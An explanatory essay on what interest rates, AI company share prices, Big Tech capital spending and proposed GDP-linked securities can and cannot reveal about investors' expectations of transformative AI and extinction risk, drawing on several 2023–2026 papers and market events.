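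Someone who expects transformative AI soon may have little use for the winnings from a bet on rising bond yields, because they would be dead if AI caused extinction and rich anyway if it caused explosive economic growth. The bet is worth making only if other investors change their minds and yields rise well before transformative AI arrives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about extinction, argued in the comments on *AGI and the EMH* that bond traders won't bet on extinction from AI. He imagined alarming news that made a tenth of them pay attention to AI, and a tenth of those take sudden extinction seriously. Those traders would see that ordinary savers were unlikely to change their habits soon, and that a trader who bets on extinction ends up either dead or embarrassed and out of a job. So they wouldn't bet on it, and a trader who foresees this today has no reason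 to either. Yudkowsky thinks that even a week before extinction, the best-informed traders would take time off to be with their families instead of betting.

The post's reply is that this "proves too much", because every trade depends on the price eventually moving to the correct level. But most investments can pay off without anyone else changing their mind. The owner of an undervalued share can collect dividends for decades, even if other investors never see what it is worth. A bet on extinction has no equivalent, so the reply fails in that case.

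The argument that low interest rates imply AGI is far away works much better if AI first speeds up growth for several years. Incomes and spending would then rise visibly, and in the standard model yields would rise with them, even if bond traders had never thought about AGI. Joel Becker, another commenter, found it hard to believe that artists could be storming parliament and accountants losing their jobs while the few traders needed to move prices failed to notice.

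The market could fail to correct itself in less extreme cases than Chow and colleagues allow. They conclude that this could happen only if AI takes over almost overnight and investors are also very poor at anticipating it. One commenter suggested a milder case, in which transformative AI might be ten years away and investors might recognise this only one to three years in advance. A trader who shorted bonds today would then wait at least seven years for a profit and have at most three years to use it before transformative AI arrived. If yields first fell from 2.97% back to their level of early 2022, the loss would be about 95% of the amount sold short, and the trader might have to close the position before it became profitable. Someone who expects transformative AI soon could therefore reasonably decide not to make the trade.

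People who expect AGI soon could also save less, but this affects interest rates only if very many of them do it. The world saves more than $25 trillion a year, so a billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion would reduce global saving by about 0.004%. Unless millions of people decide to save less, professional investors have to correct any mispricing.

The authors argue that some investors with a lot of money already expected AGI. They name Cathie Wood, an asset manager who expected it within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year, and Masayoshi Son, who raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. These examples show that some investors took the idea seriously, but not that it affected bond prices. Both invested in technology companies, and even the whole Vision Fund would equal only 0.6% of the $17 trillion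 Treasury market. Prices can move without much trading when everyone accepts the same news. But when investors disagree, a convinced minority has to trade against everyone who thinks it is wrong, and it may prefer to buy AI shares instead.

Most professional investors also have little reason to study the question. In the same discussion, someone who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund wrote that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a huge rise in growth. The trader said bond markets rarely react to events more than one or two years away, even when everyone knows they are coming, and added that the Federal Reserve would resist a speculative rise in yields by cutting short-term rates and buying bonds.

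The point about the Fed is less persuasive than the rest. If people wanted to borrow and spend much more, holding rates down would cause inflation, which the Fed is supposed to prevent. The observation about what traders discuss is also out of date. Fed officials now argue publicly about AI's effect on interest rates, and bond yields seem to respond to new AI models. But this attention is mostly on growth. A bond trader would earn nothing for correctly estimating the risk of extinction, so there is much less reason to trust bond prices on that risk.

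### Borrowing to spend now

Chow and colleagues have another answer to the problem of timing. It makes sense for someone who expects extinction or great wealth to borrow at today's rates and spend the money immediately, even if other investors never change their minds. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow in this way to pay for AI safety research, and call this "impatient philanthropy".

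Few people, however, can borrow on the necessary terms. Private borrowers pay more than the yield on a 30-year government bond, and lenders rarely give individuals large unsecured loans that fall due decades later. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* thought that for 99% of people the only practical option was to take out a larger mortgage and spread it over 30 years. Even then, repayments start at once, so the borrower may have repaid much of the money before AI arrives. A wealthy foundation is better placed because it can sell its long-term bonds and spend its endowment faster.

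Even people who could shift their spending may gain little from doing so. Another commenter considered a woman who has $5 million to spend over 50 years and normally spends $100,000 a year. She learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. If the interest rate is zero and her utility is logarithmic in spending, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and then $91,000 a year if the world survives. Switching to this plan is worth about as much to her as spending 3% more every year.

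That is a small reward for acting on a very large risk. If everyone shared Alice's belief, the five-year interest rate would be about 14 percentage points higher in the standard model. But each person would lose only a little by carrying on as before, and many might do so out of habit or because moving money is a nuisance. Interest rates could then stay well below the model's level.

### Securities tied to GDP

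To measure long-run growth more directly, Chow and colleagues propose bonds whose payments rise with GDP, swaps based on GDP, and markets where people can bet real money on whether GDP will pass a given level. To be useful, these markets would need enough trading for well-informed investors to make large profits. Chow and colleagues don't trust forecasting sites such as Metaculus the way they trust market prices, because those sites lack that incentive.

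The price of a yes-or-no bet on explosive growth would understate the probability of that growth, because the bet pays out when people need money least. Suppose investors see a 50% chance of a boom that makes them ten times richer. With σ = 1, a dollar in the boom is worth only a tenth as much to them as a dollar without it. They would therefore pay only about 9% as much for a contract that pays $1 if the boom happens as for one that pays $1 on the same date whether or not it happens.

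A bond whose payment grows in proportion to GDP avoids this distortion, because it pays more in the futures where each dollar matters less. At 1.8% growth a year, GDP would be 1.7 times as large after 30 years. If investors expected only that growth, the GDP-linked bond would cost about 1.7 times as much as an inflation-linked bond with a fixed payment. If they came to expect a 50% chance of explosive growth well before the bonds matured, the price ratio would double to about 3.4, assuming again that σ = 1 and that investors' spending grows in line with GDP.

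The same change in beliefs would also raise the ordinary 30-year real yield by about 2.3 points, but nobody knows what that yield would be without AI. Economists have a much better idea of normal long-run growth, so the ratio would be easier to interpret. The ratio still wouldn't measure the risk of extinction, because extinction would make both bonds worthless.

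## What the share prices of AI companies say about timing

By late 2026, AI share prices were so high that only very large profits could justify them, but long-term real interest rates were still far below where they would be if investors were confident of explosive growth. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest IPO on record. It raised about $81 billion at $83 a share, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above $83, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), which implies a company value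 of about $2.2 trillion.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). In late November the Bank of England warned that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026).

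High share prices and moderate interest rates conflict less than they seem. If investors pay 25 times annual profit for a mature company, one worth $2.2 trillion must make a profit of about $87 billion a year. That is less than 0.3% of US GDP, and a company could earn that much without the economy growing faster than usual.

### Four problems with shares as a signal

In an appendix to their 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called it "simply futile" to extract forecasts about AI from share prices. Their main reason was that unaligned AI might cause human extinction, which would make shares worthless. Expecting either aligned or unaligned AI lowers the price of a long-term bond, but the two expectations push the price of an AI company's shares in opposite directions.

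The prospect of transformative AI also raises a share's price only if the good outcome is very good for shareholders. Suppose that σ = 1 and that aligned AI brings ten years of 30% annual growth, which cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a fourteenth. If there is also a 15% chance that the AI is unaligned, a share has to pay more than about 16 times its normal dividend in the good outcome for its price to rise. A leading AI company might manage that, but most companies would not.

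Even a company that built aligned AI might not keep the profits. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns at the time, and other developers might have signed a "Windfall Clause", a promise to give away profits above some threshold. Chow and colleagues also thought it very plausible that a government would try to nationalise a company with transformative technology.

Another problem was that some leading developers were private. If investors expected transformative AI within a year, but only from OpenAI, share indexes might not reflect it. The November 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues compares this to buying car companies' shares at the turn of the twentieth century. Ford was not founded until 1903, and General Motors not until 1908.

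Anthropic's IPO weakens this objection, because anyone can now buy shares in a leading developer and see their market price. The objection never applied to Google DeepMind, whose parent company, Alphabet, was already public. But Anthropic's share price has only a short history, and it also reflects the company's ordinary business of selling AI models. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, judging by its size and the first day's valuation. The company that builds transformative AI may also not exist yet.

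### Faster growth can lower share prices

The remaining problem is that faster growth raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If dividends grow at a constant rate g and investors require a return of r, then

price/dividend = 1/(r − g)

For the whole stock market, it is natural to assume that dividends grow as fast as the economy. If we ignore the extra return that investors demand for risk, the Ramsey rule then gives r. The table shows the result when ρ = 4%.

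| σ | Price/dividend at 2% growth | Price/dividend at 4% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 33 | 50 |

With σ = 0.5, doubling growth raises the required return from 8% to 12%, which lowers share prices despite the extra dividends. With σ = 2, the required return rises only from 5% to 6%, so share prices rise. The appendix and the 2023 draft each have a sentence that reverses this condition, stating that faster growth lowers share prices when σ is greater than one. The draft's example is correct, since it cites an estimate of σ = 0.1, which would make share prices fall sharply on good news about growth.

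Economists disagree about σ. Macroeconomists often assume values below one, while specialists in asset prices typically assume values above one. The draft's regressions of interest rates on expected growth suggest it is about 1.9, which would mean that faster growth raises share prices. But the appendix cites John Cochrane, a finance economist, who argues that in practice faster growth lowers them.

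The formula breaks down for explosive growth. With σ = 2, permanent growth of 8% makes r equal to g, and the price becomes infinite. For growth of 30%, the price depends heavily on how long that growth lasts.

Past changes in interest rates also suggest that their effect on share prices depends on why rates changed. Gormsen and Lazarus (2026), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, isolate the part of rate changes that comes from pure discounting. This part explains 80% of the changes in share valuations across countries since 1990. But it accounts for only 35% of the decline in US rates, so most of that decline did not pass directly into share prices. A rise in rates caused by faster growth could likewise leave share prices little changed.

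### Inferring growth from capital spending

Companies' investment plans might be more informative than their share prices, because managers lose money if they build too much. Wachter and Wachter use the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They also use company forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027.

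They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just pays for itself, so that the capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. They also assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, which means that spending of $155 billion would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. If productivity is suddenly m times as high, companies must expand the stock to m × $620 billion and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion spent or planned for 2024–27 gives

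620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 0.75m) = 2,452

so m is about 2.7. In other words, the spending makes sense if managers believe that AI has already made their AI business 2.7 times as productive. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) describes it as a bet that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years, with a risk of bankruptcy if it does not.

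Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year, 2024–30 (points) | AI's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.8 | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 8.3 | 39% |

Even the "singularity" scenario falls well short of 30% growth a year. Wachter and Wachter placed the jumps in a period for which industry forecasts exist, rather than deriving the dates from the spending data. They chose a probability of 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

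The spending is some evidence about timing, however, because servers and chips last about four years. Equipment that a company buys in 2026 has to earn back its cost by around 2030. Managers who expected strong demand only in the 2040s would wait, so the spending is good evidence that these companies expect a lot of revenue from AI this decade. But they could earn that revenue in the moderate scenario, in which AI adds less than a percentage point a year to growth.

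The paper's estimate of 7% long-run growth comes from share prices, not from capital spending. In May 2026 the dividend yield on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter take the 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS, add a 5% premium for risk and round the total to 8%. Dividends must grow by about 7% a year to justify the index's price. They attribute all of this growth to AI, which implies a 4% chance each year after 2030 of another productivity jump. If ordinary growth accounted for two of the seven percentage points, the chance would be about 3%. Counting share buybacks, which also return money to shareholders, would reduce it further.

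This step also fits poorly with the paper's calculation of interest rates. That calculation assumes σ = 1, which makes the whole market worth 49.5 times annual consumption, whether or not further AI booms are possible. On that assumption, we can't infer the chance of a boom from a high stock market. The inference from the S&P 500 works only if the return that investors require stays fixed when expected growth rises, but the argument from interest rates requires that return to rise with expected growth.

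Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble. It could also be excessive if each company is building enough to win the whole market, since they cannot all win.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might also buy AI shares as a hedge against AI making them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which a sudden advance in AI makes the economy richer but typical households poorer, and AI shares pay out when those households need money most. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper to specifications from Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen acknowledges in the preface that one proposition, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as written. The pricing results do not depend on it.

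In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. The table shows the resulting price/dividend ratios.

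| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares, if 20% of singularities cause extinction | Other shares, same case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. At that rate, the total chance would take 69 years to reach 50%. High AI valuations are therefore compatible with long timelines if investors want protection against a bad outcome.

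The same fear also lowers interest rates, as in Maresca's 2026 model. In Chen's model, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity lowers the one-year risk-free rate by about 2.4 percentage points, though that rate starts at an unrealistically high level of almost 13%.

The effect on AI share prices depends more on how bad investors expect the singularity to be than on when they expect it. In a more extreme example, the economy grows tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share. AI shares are then so valuable as insurance that they have no finite price, even if the chance of a singularity is only 0.5% a year.

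Chen's mechanism requires the people who set share prices to expect that AI will make them poorer, but wealthy investors who already own much of the stock market may expect the opposite. The mechanism also requires that households cannot buy stakes in the private companies that would gain most from AI. If they could, most of the premium on AI shares would disappear, so stock market listings such as Anthropic's should reduce it a little.

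### When high prices cause investment

A third paper, *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), treats share prices as a cause of AI investment as well as a forecast of its results. In its model, AI takes over some of workers' tasks, and income shifts towards the owners of capital. They save more as they get richer, which lowers the long-run interest rate and makes it worthwhile to maintain more capital. The economy can therefore settle in either a low-capital or a high-capital state. If investors price shares correctly, an economy that starts in the low-capital state stays there.

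Temporary over-optimism can move the economy to the high-capital state. Investors overestimate the return on AI, share prices rise, and companies build more. If the capital stock passes a certain threshold before the optimism fades, share prices fall back but the economy continues towards the high-capital state. If the optimism fades too soon, share prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it began.

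Caballero illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Investors initially expect an extra return of five percentage points a year, which never arrives. The threshold is 11% above the initial capital stock, and the high-capital state is 33% above it. The transition succeeds if the optimism takes 20 years to fall by half, but fails if it takes one year. The real interest rate is about 3.0% in the low-capital state and 2.6% in the high-capital state, but it rises during the boom because companies need so much money to invest.

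Caballero changed the role of wealthy savers between versions of the paper. In the January 2026 abstract, he emphasised that growing wealth lowers the return capitalists require and that high valuations sustain the transition. In the July version, the high valuations are always temporary and low interest rates come only after the boom, so high AI share prices and rising real rates go together for a while. That fits the years since 2022, although inflation and government borrowing could also explain the rise in rates.

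The model contains no date for AGI and no explosive growth. It is relevant to timing mainly because share prices could affect when advanced AI arrives. A crash could delay it by cutting off funding for data centres, even if investors had been right about what the technology could do.

### Reading timelines from valuations

A share price depends on the chance that AI succeeds, the size of the profits, the company's share of them, and when they arrive. Each of the four forecasts in the table would justify a value of about $2 trillion if investors required a return of 8% a year, the company earned nothing before the date shown, and investors then paid 25 times its annual profit.

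| Years until profits arrive | Chance of success | Total AI profits per year | Company's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25% | $1.6 trillion | 25% |
| 12 | 50% | $1.6 trillion | 25% |
| 12 | 25% | $1.6 trillion | 50% |
| 21 | 100% | $1.6 trillion | 25% |

A nine-year delay halves the price, and so does halving the chance of success. Someone who saw only the price could not tell whether investors thought AI had a small chance of arriving in 2029 or was certain to arrive in 2047.

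A discussion under the appendix by Chow and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook when revenue would arrive. One commenter estimated that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI could bring in up to $105 billion for Microsoft. Since Microsoft's shares were worth about ten times its revenue, the commenter thought this could add $1 trillion, or 60%, to the company's value. Microsoft's shares rose by only about 1% when it announced the investment, which the commenter took as a sign that the market was inefficient. Another commenter pointed out that the multiple applies to *annual* revenue. If the $105 billion arrived evenly over ten years, it would add only about 6% to Microsoft's value, even if success were certain.

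The appendix names Ajeya Cotra and Matthew Barnett among those who had used share prices to gauge the market's view of AI timelines. One person whose post it linked replied that semiconductor shares were still a useful signal when compared with other shares. Chipmakers are mostly publicly traded and hard to displace, and they can profit whichever AI developer wins. The comparison also removes much of the effect of interest rates, which change the value of all shares. Shares in Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, had already risen by about 161% in less than a year.

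This answers two of the four objections well, but the comparison still can't isolate when investors expect AGI. Demand for chips would also soar if AI were very profitable but fell short of AGI. Chip shares also don't respond reliably to news about AI progress, since Andrews and Farboodi found little consistent movement in Nvidia's shares around major model releases.

Spending on AI doesn't alone show that investors expect AGI, because Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario justifies the same spending through 2027 without any further breakthrough. Critics of the boom, however, often assume that it depends on AGI arriving soon. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) describes a trillion-dollar bet that superintelligence is imminent. Storm (2025) argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that the industry is betting on reaching AGI by adding more data and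 computing power, that this strategy must fail, and that the data-centre bubble will burst. Some executives may well be making that bet.

A crash would be just as hard to interpret. The forum post *AI stocks could crash* suggests that a fall in AI shares might mean that investors expect less deployment of AI in the near term, but correctly adds that this depends on the cause. *Updating our AI bubble call* (2026) says there is probably a bubble because spending and valuations have moved even further ahead of profits. Such a bubble could burst because competition passed most of the gains to customers, even if AI kept improving on schedule. Telecoms shares collapsed after 2000, but internet use kept growing, partly over fibre-optic cables that telecoms investors had paid for.
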